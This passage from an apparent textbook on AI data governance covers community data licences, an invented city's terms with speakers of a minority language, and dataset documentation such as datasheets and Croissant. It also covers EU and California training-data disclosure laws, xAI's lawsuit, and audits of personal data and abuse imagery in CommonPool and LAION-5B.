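|---|---|---|
| Kenyan start-up | Free | Free |
| Indian start-up | Free | Pays |
| Chinese AI company | Free | Pays |
| American AI company | Pays or provides a benefit | Pays |
| American university | Pays or provides a benefit | Free for non-commercial research |

A linguist at an American university would have to negotiate before opening the Dholuo files, which seems a poor result for a licence aimed at large companies. Esethu works better in that case. Someone who wanted to combine thirty African languages might also face thirty separate licences, some with terms that conflict.

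*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of donated speech, as a well-governed alternative. Volunteers choose to contribute recordings, which then enter the public domain. This is much easier for researchers, but volunteers can't refuse any use of their recordings after release.

Omino replies that the communities want to share, and that openness as it works now harms them. The JW300 case supports part of this, since ordinary copyright shut African researchers out before any community licence existed. The Havasupai ban is the hardest example because it may have prevented research that would have helped the tribe's own members, who had wanted a study because diabetes was common among them. But the tribe bears most of that loss, which is a good reason to leave the decision to the tribe.

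### The invented city and the speakers of D

The invented city has 40 hours of calls in language D. It holds back ten for testing and trains on the other 30, with an estimated error of 23.3%. An association of D speakers now offers 120 hours of new recordings if its members get a say and a service that works. By the city's simple rule, training on 150 hours would reduce the error in D to about 13.2%. To cover the transcription, the city would transcribe 120 fewer hours of language A, whose error would rise from 9.2% to 9.7%.

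Since D's speakers may not be an Indigenous people, the city doesn't advertise the deal as CARE. Carroll and colleagues asked in 2021 that others not take over the principles while Indigenous peoples were still working out how to apply them. The city borrows some of the ideas and drafts these terms:

1. **Who decides.** D speakers elect a council of seven for two years. Anyone who lives in the city and speaks D may vote, whether or not they belong to the association. The council can't release a recording that its speaker has refused to share.
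2. **Use.** The city may use the recordings only to transcribe help-line calls in text that staff can search. Any other use needs the council's written agreement.
3. **The model.** The same limits apply to any model trained on the recordings. The city may not sell it or pass it on.
4. **Storage.** The recordings stay on a server that opens only with two keys, one held by the city and one by the council.
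5. **Pay.** The city pays speakers, transcribers and council members by the hour, at the rate it pays its interpreters.
6. **Service.** The recogniser must get no more than 15% of words wrong in D, on test calls that the council has approved. Until it does, people transcribe the calls in D.
7. **Breach.** The city stops the use at once and has 30 days to put things right. If it fails, it deletes the recordings, retires the model and pays the association a fixed sum.

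These wages are for time and work, unlike the payment for old calls that the city ruled out, and nobody has to give up a private conversation to earn them.

These terms are easier to enforce than a public licence because the council knows who has the data. The city can't promise to defy a court order, though, and some speakers fear that the police will one day ask for the recordings. The association therefore has people act out invented problems over the phone, so the new recordings will contain very little that the police could use.

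## Documenting the dataset and disclosing what is in it

An engineer who joins in three years can follow the terms the invented city drafted with the speakers of D only if she can find them. She will also need details of the city's other decisions, such as how many hours it took from language A and where its transcribers grew up. Dataset makers have often kept such facts in their heads or in old emails, and Jewitt and colleagues showed how easily people lose track of even a licence once others build on the data. Researchers have proposed standard records that stay with a dataset. More recently, the EU and California have begun to require AI developers to tell the public what data they trained on.

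### The datasheet

Electronics manufacturers supply even cheap components with a datasheet that lists their limits and operating conditions. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that dataset makers write a similar document by answering more than fifty questions in seven sections. The last column of the table gives a real case for each section.

| Section | What the makers state | A case where it matters |
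|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset, who made it and who paid | Researchers collected the Pima Indians' records to study diabetes, and others reused them as a practice problem |
| Composition | What each example is, how many there are, whom they cover, what is missing or wrong, and whether anyone is identifiable | About 45% of ImageNet's competition pictures came from the United States and 1% from China |
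| Collection process | How and when they got the examples, who did the work and for what pay, and whether the people concerned knew, agreed and can withdraw | Nobody asked the people in IBM's million Flickr photographs |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What they removed, filled in or labelled, and whether they kept the raw data | Darapaneni and colleagues filled six empty cells in the Cleveland heart-disease file, and disclosed it |
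| Uses | What people have done with the dataset, and what nobody should do with it | Crisis Text Line's conversations helped to build customer-service software |
| Distribution | Who may have the dataset, when, and under what licence | None of the 89 models built on Wukong100m kept its ban on commercial use |
| Maintenance | Who answers questions, corrects errors, keeps old versions and removes people's data | People could still download one dataset in 2020, after its hosts had taken it down in 2019 |

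Gebru and colleagues wanted the questions to make dataset makers slow down and think. They advise makers to read the questions before collecting data, when a bad answer can still change the plan, and they oppose automating the answers because makers would then skip the thinking.

People who did not create a dataset can also write its datasheet. In 2021 Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent wrote one for BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books that developers had used to train well-known language models. They called its lack of documentation "documentation debt" and found thousands of duplicate books, a strong skew toward certain genres and signs that the collection violated the copyright terms of many books.

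Documenting a problem with a dataset doesn't fix it. Van Strien's page for the million Bluesky posts answered many of the questions in a datasheet, but he could only have answered the one about consent by saying that he had not asked users for it.

### Shorter records, and records for machines

A general form may omit questions specific to language data. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the data statement in 2018 for collections of text and speech. It describes the language variety, the situation in which people spoke, the quality of any recording, and the speakers and annotators, including details such as their age, gender and origin. The city's note on which regional form of D each transcriber grew up with would belong in a data statement.

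The Dataset Nutrition Label, which Sarah Holland and colleagues proposed in the same year, is modelled on food packaging. It puts the main facts about a dataset and some simple statistics in a standard layout, so that engineers can compare datasets quickly when choosing one.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, released Croissant in 2024 as a format for describing datasets in a way software can read. The dataset's publisher adds a small structured file that gives the name and licence, lists the data files and explains what each column contains, in a vocabulary that search engines can already process. A program can then find and load the dataset without custom code. An extension adds fields for how people collected and labelled the data and for known biases.

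Hugging Face, Kaggle and other platforms generate the basic Croissant file automatically, so hundreds of thousands of datasets have one. But a platform can fill in only what it can read from the files, such as their names and column types. The generated file won't show whether anyone asked the people in the data for consent. Gaps like this made Gebru and colleagues wary of automating documentation.

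### How complete the records are

Hugging Face asks everyone who uploads a dataset to describe it on a page called a dataset card. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou analysed 7,433 of these cards. Every suggested section was filled in for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. Card writers wrote most about what the dataset was and how its files were organised, and least about considerations for using it, the section meant to cover social impact, bias and limitations.

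Popular datasets may attract people who improve their cards, or good cards may attract users, and we can't tell these explanations apart from the figures alone. The figures do suggest that an engineer will usually find a card for a well-known dataset but probably won't find much documentation for an obscure one.

Models have similar gaps. In a separate analysis of 32,111 pages of model documentation, Liang and other researchers found that only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face had a model card. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that few models on the platform list their training data. These counts set a low bar, since they measure only whether somebody wrote something.

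### Three entries for the invented city

The city could describe its dataset as "about 1,000 hours of help-line speech in four languages, obtained in line with applicable laws". That would be accurate and nearly useless. Three of the entries it writes instead are these:

> *Composition: whom does the dataset leave out?* The dataset has 1,000 transcribed hours: 455 in A, 250 in B, 135 in C and 160 in D. All but 120 of these hours come from people who rang the help line in one year and released their recordings. Callers released 60% of the recorded hours in A and 20% in D, and we don't know how the callers who did not release theirs differ. Members of the D speakers' association acted out the other 120 hours, all in D. Nobody in the acted calls is really frightened or ill, so we expect more errors on real calls.

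> *Collection process: did the people in the recordings agree?* After each call we sent the caller the attached message in their own language, and treated a lack of reply as a refusal. We also asked the staff who took the calls, some of whom may have found it hard to refuse us. We did not ask the people callers mentioned. Transcribers removed names and other identifying details but may have missed some.

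> *Uses: what is the dataset not for?* This dataset is only for turning help-line calls into text that staff can search. It may not be used to identify callers by voice or to judge their mood, and it may not be sold. Any new use of the D recordings needs the written agreement of the D speakers' council. We expect the software to get about 13% of words wrong in D and 10% in A, so staff must never decide what a caller is owed from a transcript alone. The head of the help line is responsible for this dataset.

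The city would rather not publish some of this, particularly the line about staff, but readers could not work it out from the recordings. It does withhold the districts the D callers rang from, which a thorough data statement might include. With about 400 real calls from a small community, a district and an age could be enough to identify someone.

### Article 10 of the AI Act

Documentation is voluntary for most datasets. The main exception in EU law is Article 10 of the AI Act, which covers data for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets public benefits. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system will be used, and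 reflect the place and setting of that use.

This wording is closer to coverage than to a miniature of the population, since it starts from the people the system will affect. A provider could still argue about how much coverage is sufficient. Shen and colleagues say such qualifiers make the requirement difficult, though not impossible, to apply.

Article 10 also requires providers to document where their data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. They must state their assumptions, look for biases that could harm people and identify gaps in the data. A completed datasheet would cover much of this, but perhaps not all. A review of 2,200 papers on trustworthy AI found mismatches between existing ways of documenting datasets and the aims of European regulation.

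The EU has postponed the application of Article 10 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Even then, the public will see few of these records, because most go to regulators and to the organisations that deploy the system.

The invented city's recogniser is probably not high-risk while it only makes calls searchable. It could become high-risk if the city used it to help rank emergency calls or decide on benefits, and the 20% of hours that D speakers released would then need a much better explanation.

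### The training-data summary

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train them. Providers must use a template from the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these models. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, the aims include transparency about text and data protected by law and helping copyright holders and others enforce their rights.

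The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *General FAQ* tells providers to publish the summary by the time they release the model, on their website and wherever they distribute the model, and to update it every six months if further training on new data changes its content.

The template has three parts. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model went on sale in the EU, shows how one leading developer fills it in.

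| Part of the template | What it asks for | OpenAI's answer for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General information | Provider, model, release date, languages, and a size range for each type of data | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, 1 million hours of audio and 1 million of video |
| 2. Data sources | Public datasets | Common Crawl, and others described only by type |
| | Private data from third parties | Partnerships, with no names |
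| | Data from crawlers | GPTBot, about March 2013 to May 2026, with kinds of site but no domain names |
| | User data | Conversations in products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
| | Synthetic data | Output of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and other models |
| | Other sources | Examples written by OpenAI, its vendors and experienced professionals |
| 3. Data processing | Respect for copyright opt-outs, and removal of illegal content | GPTBot obeys robots.txt, OpenAI avoids sites on an American list of piracy markets, and filters "may include" several kinds |

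OpenAI answered almost every question, but a novelist or a small newspaper can't tell from the answers whether their pages are in the data. This is partly because of how the template is designed. Its middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000, and its top range has no upper limit.

OpenAI is responsible for other gaps. The template calls for a list of the websites that supplied the most data, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, but OpenAI lists categories such as "region-specific portals". The collection period begins in 2013, before OpenAI existed, and OpenAI introduced GPTBot only in 2023. The earliest pages presumably came from someone else's archive, but OpenAI names no other source in the section on crawlers.

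### Grading the summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, devised a way to grade these documents. They broke the template into small checks, such as whether the provider gives a name and, separately, a contact. They also included 30 checks on the document itself, for a total of 242. The section on crawled data has 46 checks and the section on user data has 14.

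An evaluator scores each check 1 if the answer is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or useless, then multiplies the score by a weight for importance. Questions that don't apply are excluded. The weighted scores are combined into two percentages with letter grades, one for transparency and one for usefulness. Transparency covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. Usefulness covers how easily readers can access and understand the information.

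By January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had searched model pages, legal pages and technical reports and found four summaries, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They added a fifth document, a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but didn't claim to follow it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
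| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

When asked whether it had trained on public datasets, Microsoft replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". It left out the part on user data. Blankvoort and colleagues conclude in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that the other four clearly meet the Act's standard, and that well-funded laboratories could do what small teams had managed.

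Their scores have limits. One evaluator graded each summary and another checked the work, so their agreement is weak evidence that outside evaluators would give the same grades. They acknowledge that they chose the weights without consulting the artists, publishers or regulators meant to use the summaries. Developers with simple sources also have an easier task. Bria, for example, trained only on licensed pictures, which the template lets it describe briefly. An evaluator also can't tell from the summary alone whether it is true.

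### After enforcement began

For a year the AI Office could not fine anyone for ignoring the rule that requires a public summary of training data, and the large developers mostly ignored it. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduces what OpenAI, Google and Mistral published about training data with the models they released between August and early December 2025, which was one to three sentences each. All three companies had signed a code of practice that commits them to publishing the summary.

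On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to impose fines. OpenAI dated its summary for GPT-5.5 four days earlier. Five days after the deadline, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which grades the summaries, had found 39. By early December it had found 80 and graded 64, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. All the leading developers that had published nothing in January now have summaries, and their grades are mediocre.

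| Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias (France) | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | B+ to A | A+ |
| Google | C+ | C |
| xAI | C to C+ | C |
| Mistral | C | C |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | D to C+ | F to C |

The lab also has a preliminary list of 46 models that seem to need a summary and lack one, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, and if Sol is a version of the same model, it may not need its own.

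AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes what was wrong with the August batch of summaries. Most developers said they used Common Crawl but not which of its dated versions, so nobody could look up the pages. No developer named the sites it crawled. Mistral didn't identify its crawler, so site owners can't block it by name. Anthropic wrote that "some data" dated from before a certain day, and Microsoft that it "may use" a filter for illegal content. The lab also had trouble finding the summaries and suggests that the AI Office host them all in one place.

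On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, which went beyond training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright compliance, and that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, didn't name the recipients. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and says it now expects providers to have their paperwork ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The AI Accountability Lab says the office is now investigating the summaries too.

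### California's twelve topics

California's law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026 to anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, even free of charge, and covers releases since January 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" on their website that addresses twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the data serve the system's purpose
3. how many data points there are, in ranges or estimates
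4. what types of data points they are
5. whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data, or whether all are in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the data
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. how and why the developer cleaned or processed the data
10. the period of collection, and whether it continues
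11. when the developer first used the data
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

The list overlaps heavily with the European template, but California provides no form and doesn't explain how much detail "high-level" requires. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok, xAI's chatbot, trained on one of her drawings. She may get a source and a range of dates to follow up, but she won't get a list of works because the law doesn't require one.

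AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. California would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, which allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation. A court might count a missing summary as one violation or as one for each user, so with a million users the maximum fine could be $2,500 or $2.5 billion. In Europe the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic didn't sue and posted disclosures instead.

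xAI's trade-secret claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, under which the government may not take private property without compensation. Trade secrets can count as property, and xAI says that its datasets are valuable because rivals don't know what is in them. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, sees one real strength in this. The law reaches back to models that developers released before it existed, when they could reasonably have expected to keep their data secret. But if the state accepts disclosures as general as OpenAI's, xAI will find it hard to show that it has to give any secret away.

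The other claim is that the law compels speech, which the First Amendment restricts. The outcome depends largely on how strictly the court examines the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law closely fits that interest. California says the summaries are ordinary product information, or "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Courts give governments more room to regulate commercial speech.

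In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He applied an intermediate test and found that xAI was unlikely to win. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* reports that he accepted that training data might be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not shown its own data or methods were more sensitive than its competitors'.

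xAI appealed, and a federal appeals court heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. This is a fair question for a law that lists topics and sets no level of detail. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the duty to publish remains in force.

The Knight Institute argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that courts should apply a relaxed test to any law that gives the public accurate information about a product. Whitmer and Rashkovich, of a non-profit that also filed a brief, warn in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (2026) that a win for xAI would give companies a way to challenge every state law on AI transparency. Sokhansanj expects that xAI's arguments could also weaken disclosure rules on finance, health and the environment if courts accepted them.

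### What people want to know, and what the laws make public

Shen and colleagues argue that disclosure laws would achieve less than lawmakers hope even if xAI loses and every developer fills in every form. Their first objection, the "specification gap", is that the laws require developers to disclose facts that don't answer the questions the laws are meant to settle. For each common question, Shen and colleagues identify the least disclosure that would answer it.

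| Question | Least disclosure that would answer it | Do these laws require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do the data include personal information? | A general description | Yes |
| Is my book, photograph or name in the data? | A search service that answers yes or no | No |
| Do the data represent people like me? | A large random sample, or all the data | No |
| Did the people who labelled the data earn a fair wage? | Details of the workers and their pay | No |

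Engineers can also give a small group's examples more weight during training, and Shen and colleagues point out that none of the laws requires developers to disclose this.

The "enforcement gap" concerns whether developers comply and whether anyone can check what they publish. Advocates often compare training-data summaries to nutrition labels on food, but Shen and colleagues find the comparison discouraging. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random products and found that the labels on 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008 the agency won only two court injunctions over misleading labels, and it gave up random testing.

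An outsider who has only the finished model can't reliably prove that a training-data summary is false. A model may never repeat a passage it learned from, and it may produce a passage word for word without having trained on it, by joining fragments from elsewhere. Few regulators employ people who could attempt the check.

Developers also have a reason to stay vague, because a company that admits using particular books gives the authors' lawyers evidence. Anthropic settled with authors for $1.5 billion, and a fine for an empty summary may look small by comparison. California's law gives private citizens little help. They would have to show that they lost money because the developer failed to disclose, and they could win a court order or restitution but not a penalty.

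Finally, publishing information doesn't always change what people do, a problem called the "impact gap". American home buyers receive up to 50 disclosure forms with a federal mortgage, but the forms haven't stopped predatory lending. After a new law on sesame allergens, more foods listed sesame, because companies risk little by declaring too much. Something similar may be happening with AI. Maynard compared summaries and found that Meta, OpenAI and xAI answer yes to every category of source. The answers may well be true, but they don't help a customer choose between the three.

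Customers who care where training data comes from have some choice, because Apertus and Bria 3.2 were trained on far fewer kinds of sources. But these models are much less capable than the leading ones, and few people will give up a good assistant over its training data.

### The reasons behind the contents

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a complete list of a dataset's contents would leave out the most important thing, the developer's reasons for including what it did. His clearest example is web crawlers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run their own, and outsiders don't know how these crawlers find new pages or decide which to fetch first. Research on other crawlers shows that these choices can favour institutional sites that are older, well linked and in English. A reader who learns that the data include "educational content" can't tell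 from this that the crawler never found a Welsh school's site.

Orr also objects that teams build datasets by trial and error but later document the process as an orderly series of steps. The documentation leaves out the options they discarded, so readers can't argue that the team should have chosen one of them. He calls the current disclosures "transparency theater", a phrase he borrows from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek.

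His criticism applies well to the AI Act's template and less well to a good datasheet, which records how and why the makers collected the data. But makers can tidy up the account in a datasheet too, especially if they write it at the end. Recording decisions as archivists do, which Jo and Gebru recommend, would help if teams did it as they went along.

### Trade secrets and other replies

Developers' strongest argument against detailed disclosure is that it helps competitors. In its appeal, xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. Open Future answers that there is hardly any secret to protect. It expects that an honest list of the top 10% of domains would look nearly the same for every large developer, because they have all taken everything they could reach, and it suspects that companies would rather not make this obvious.

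No large developer has published such a list, so nobody can test the prediction. It seems likely to hold for web text, but less likely for the examples that developers commission from experts, the proportions in which they mix sources and the filters they apply, which probably do give them an advantage. The European template doesn't require developers to disclose the proportions. A rule could reasonably require the domain names and let companies keep the mixture secret. California's SB 53, a separate AI safety law, already lets companies black out trade secrets in what they publish.

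Another reply accepts that ordinary users won't read these disclosures. Shen and colleagues themselves recommend writing them for journalists, researchers and campaigners who can interpret them, and the AI Accountability Lab's grades are a small example of such interpretation. The effect so far is modest. Blankvoort and colleagues contacted the four developers that had published summaries, but by the time they wrote, only the Apertus team had replied, promising to address their criticisms next time. The summary for Apertus v1.5 then got a B+ for transparency, down from its predecessor's A.

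Whitmer and Rashkovich describe a more dramatic benefit. Researchers found images of child sexual abuse in a widely used training dataset, and the public learned of it only because outsiders could examine the dataset itself. No one would have learned this from a summary that described the dataset as pictures and captions from the web, so the case supports access to the data, not just a summary of it.

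Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index puts some pressure on companies by scoring and comparing what they disclose about their models. In December 2025 it covered 13 companies. Orr reports that training data remained among the most opaque subjects, particularly its properties and how companies acquire it. Shen and colleagues complain that it is unclear which protection, such as privacy or copyright, each of the index's original ten data indicators is meant to improve. A company could therefore raise its score by disclosing information that helps nobody.

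Even a limited disclosure requirement also forces a company to keep track of its data. A developer that doesn't know which version of Common Crawl it used can't tell whether a site had already refused crawlers when that version was collected. This record-keeping may be the most useful effect of the laws, though outsiders can't confirm it because it happens inside the company.

Neither Article 53 nor AB 2013 applies to the invented city, since its recogniser is not a general-purpose model and serves no Californians. The city publishes its datasheet anyway and attaches a log that staff fill in on the day of each decision. One entry records that the city took 120 hours from language A to make room for the D speakers' recordings, expected the error rate in A to rise by half a point as a result, and overruled two members of its panel who thought this unfair.

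## Auditing, correcting and withdrawing a dataset

The invented city's datasheet contains only what the city's staff know and choose to write down. A sceptic with access could check it by listening to all 1,000 hours, which would take about six months of working days. Nobody could check a large web-scraped dataset this way. DataComp CommonPool, a 2023 dataset for training models on pictures and captions, holds 12.8 billion pairs. Looking at one pair a second without stopping would take about 400 years.

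An outside auditor draws a random sample of the dataset, searches it with software for suspicious patterns, checks the matches by hand and uses the confirmed ones to estimate the total in the full dataset.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 random items from a dataset of 10 billion and finds no violations. If the true rate of violations is *p*, the chance that all 10,000 items are clean is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. She can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, but at that rate the dataset could still contain about 3 million violations.

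In general, if an event hasn't happened in *n* cases, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who hadn't yet had a disaster with a new operation. After 100 operations without one, a surgeon can claim only that the risk is probably below 3%.

The rule assumes that the sample is random and that the auditor recognises every violation in it. If she misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6 million items.

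### The CommonPool audit

CommonPool is a table of image web addresses and captions from Common Crawl's archives of 2014 to 2022. Users run a script to download the images from the original sites. The makers filtered out sexual content and ran a face detector so that the script blurs faces unless the user turns this off. They acknowledged in the datasheet that sensitive data probably remained. By the time Hong, Hutson and colleagues checked how much remained, for *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), people had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions 2.2 million times.

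In April 2025, Hong and colleagues tried to download a random 12.8 million pairs, one in every thousand, but about a fifth of the links no longer worked. They used one tool to read any text in the pictures and another to flag names, addresses and identity numbers. The second tool made many mistakes, such as taking random digits for account numbers, so they counted only what they had confirmed by eye.

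Their search for résumés shows how much work this takes. Keywords such as "curriculum vitae" produced 3,770 matches, of which they could download 3,634. Only 805 of these were legible and seemed to describe real people. The auditors looked for each person online and kept a résumé only if a LinkedIn profile or news story matched it on at least three details, such as job title and graduation year, which left 168. Multiplying by a thousand gives an estimate of 168,000 for the whole dataset, and the range in the table accounts for sampling error.

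| What the auditors looked for | Pairs searched | Confirmed | Estimate for all of CommonPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés of people they could find online | 12.8 million | 168 | 136,000 to 200,000 |
| Pictures from children's sites in American privacy schemes | 12.8 million | 315 | 272,000 to 358,000 |
| Pictures of human faces that the makers' detector missed | 100,000 | 854 | 100 to 119 million |

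Of the 315 pictures from children's sites, 14 showed a child. Elsewhere the auditors found credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports and US social security numbers. Some résumés gave the applicant's race or disability, or the birth dates of their children. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and condition. The parents may well have agreed to its use in a news article, but that isn't consent to use it for training a model.

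To test the face-blurring, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's commercial face detector on 100,000 random pictures. In 1,445 of them, it found a face where the dataset makers' free tool had found none. A check by eye found real people in 854 of these, drawings in 357 and false alarms in 234. Most of the missed faces were under 400 square pixels, which would make many of them hard to recognise. Still, 52 of the 854 pictures came with a name and 48 showed children. Amazon's tool misses faces too, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

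Blurring also does not remove a person's name from a caption. The makers published the position of every face they had detected so that the script could blur them, and these positions also help anyone who wants to collect faces.

The makers had reported that models trained on blurred pictures performed about as well as the others, so better blurring would probably have had little effect on performance. Hong and colleagues conclude that automatic cleaning can't remove all personal data at this scale, since a filter that fails on 0.1% of 12.8 billion items lets nearly 13 million through. They want makers to measure how well their filters work before release and publish the result. The count by Hong and colleagues is a minimum, because they searched text mainly in English and their tools miss some cases.

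### Accessible and "publicly available"

Hong and colleagues argue that being able to open a page doesn't make the personal data on it "publicly available" in law, although developers often defend scraping by saying that the data were already public. The GDPR protects personal data wherever a collector finds them. California and Oregon exempt publicly available information, but a company relying on what a person posted needs a reasonable basis to believe that the person lawfully made it public. A crawler can't determine who uploaded a picture or for what audience.

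One picture in the sample showed a military document with a social security number. The auditors traced it to a social media account under the same name, but CommonPool's link pointed to a copy on another site. Deleting the post would not have removed the copy from the dataset. Another site, which supplied 0.4% of the pairs, or about 50 million, now requires visitors to log in, but its captions and web addresses are still in the table.

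Hong and colleagues want state legislators to exclude indiscriminately scraped personal data from the exemption unless the collector can show that the person it describes intended unrestricted reuse, which few scrapers could show for anyone.

The paper goes too far in saying that CommonPool as a whole fails the existing test. Elsewhere it explains that California's law also exempts information from widely distributed media and requires a case-by-case assessment. About 113,000 pairs in the paper's sample mention celebrities, and many of those are probably press pictures that would qualify. The argument is much stronger for the résumés and passports. California's law also covers only businesses, so university researchers could compile a dataset that a large company couldn't freely use.

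### Illegal images in LAION-5B

CommonPool's makers modelled it on LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion image links released in 2022 by the German non-profit LAION. Developers trained Stable Diffusion and other image generators on parts of it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. He identified 3,226 suspected images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media.

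A random sample would almost certainly have missed the confirmed images, which made up about 1.7 in every 10 million links. A sample of 10,000 links would have had less than a 0.2% chance of including even one, and an auditor would need about 17 million links to be 95% sure of finding one. Thiel instead used hashes, short codes calculated from files. Identical files give identical hashes, and some kinds of hash stay similar when a picture is resized or recompressed. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, so an auditor can look for matches without opening the pictures. According to Fortune (2023), Stanford worked with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and other charities, and they reported the links to law enforcement.

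LAION took the dataset down on the day it saw the report and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, since people who find a security flaw usually warn the owner first. But *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) had already given LAION a more general warning by reporting misogynistic and pornographic material in its earlier dataset, LAION-400M.

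The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) compared its links with more than 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations, along with Thiel's list, and removed 2,236 matches. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose children's private information. LAION's original filters had missed all of these links, and the organisation now advises anyone building a dataset from the web to get the hash lists first.

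LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on links to abuse images and says this figure refutes larger estimates. But that bound covers only images that the organisations supplying the hash lists knew about in July 2024, because a hash list can't identify an image that nobody has reported.

Cleaning the list also did not change the models already trained on it. Thiel praised LAION's improvements but wanted developers to withdraw those models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. That same week, the company Runway removed an older version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face and said it was routinely retiring research models it no longer maintained.

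### Correcting and retiring a dataset

Trenham and Steer's manifesto asks for data that are "revisable", but says little about the procedure. Later work on datasets and benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models, suggests these steps:

1. Number every version and record what changed, so that other researchers can say which one they used.
2. Name a person who receives reports of errors, and publish the decisions.
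3. Give people a way to have their data deleted that doesn't require them to find every copy themselves.
4. Keep a list of who has the dataset, and write to them when something is wrong.
5. When the dataset has to go, leave a permanent page that explains why.

Makers of link lists have often failed at the third step. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own medical photographs through LAION-5B and asked for their removal. Someone at LAION replied that the hosting website was responsible because LAION stored no images. The website was responsible for the files, but LAION could still have deleted its link.

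After 2023, LAION handled the fourth step well. It couldn't publish a list of the links it had removed, because that would have been a directory of illegal images. It also removed about 65 million other links that a filter had flagged for suspicious content, so anyone with an old copy can delete whatever is missing from the new list without learning which links led to abuse images. People who download the new version must give their affiliation.

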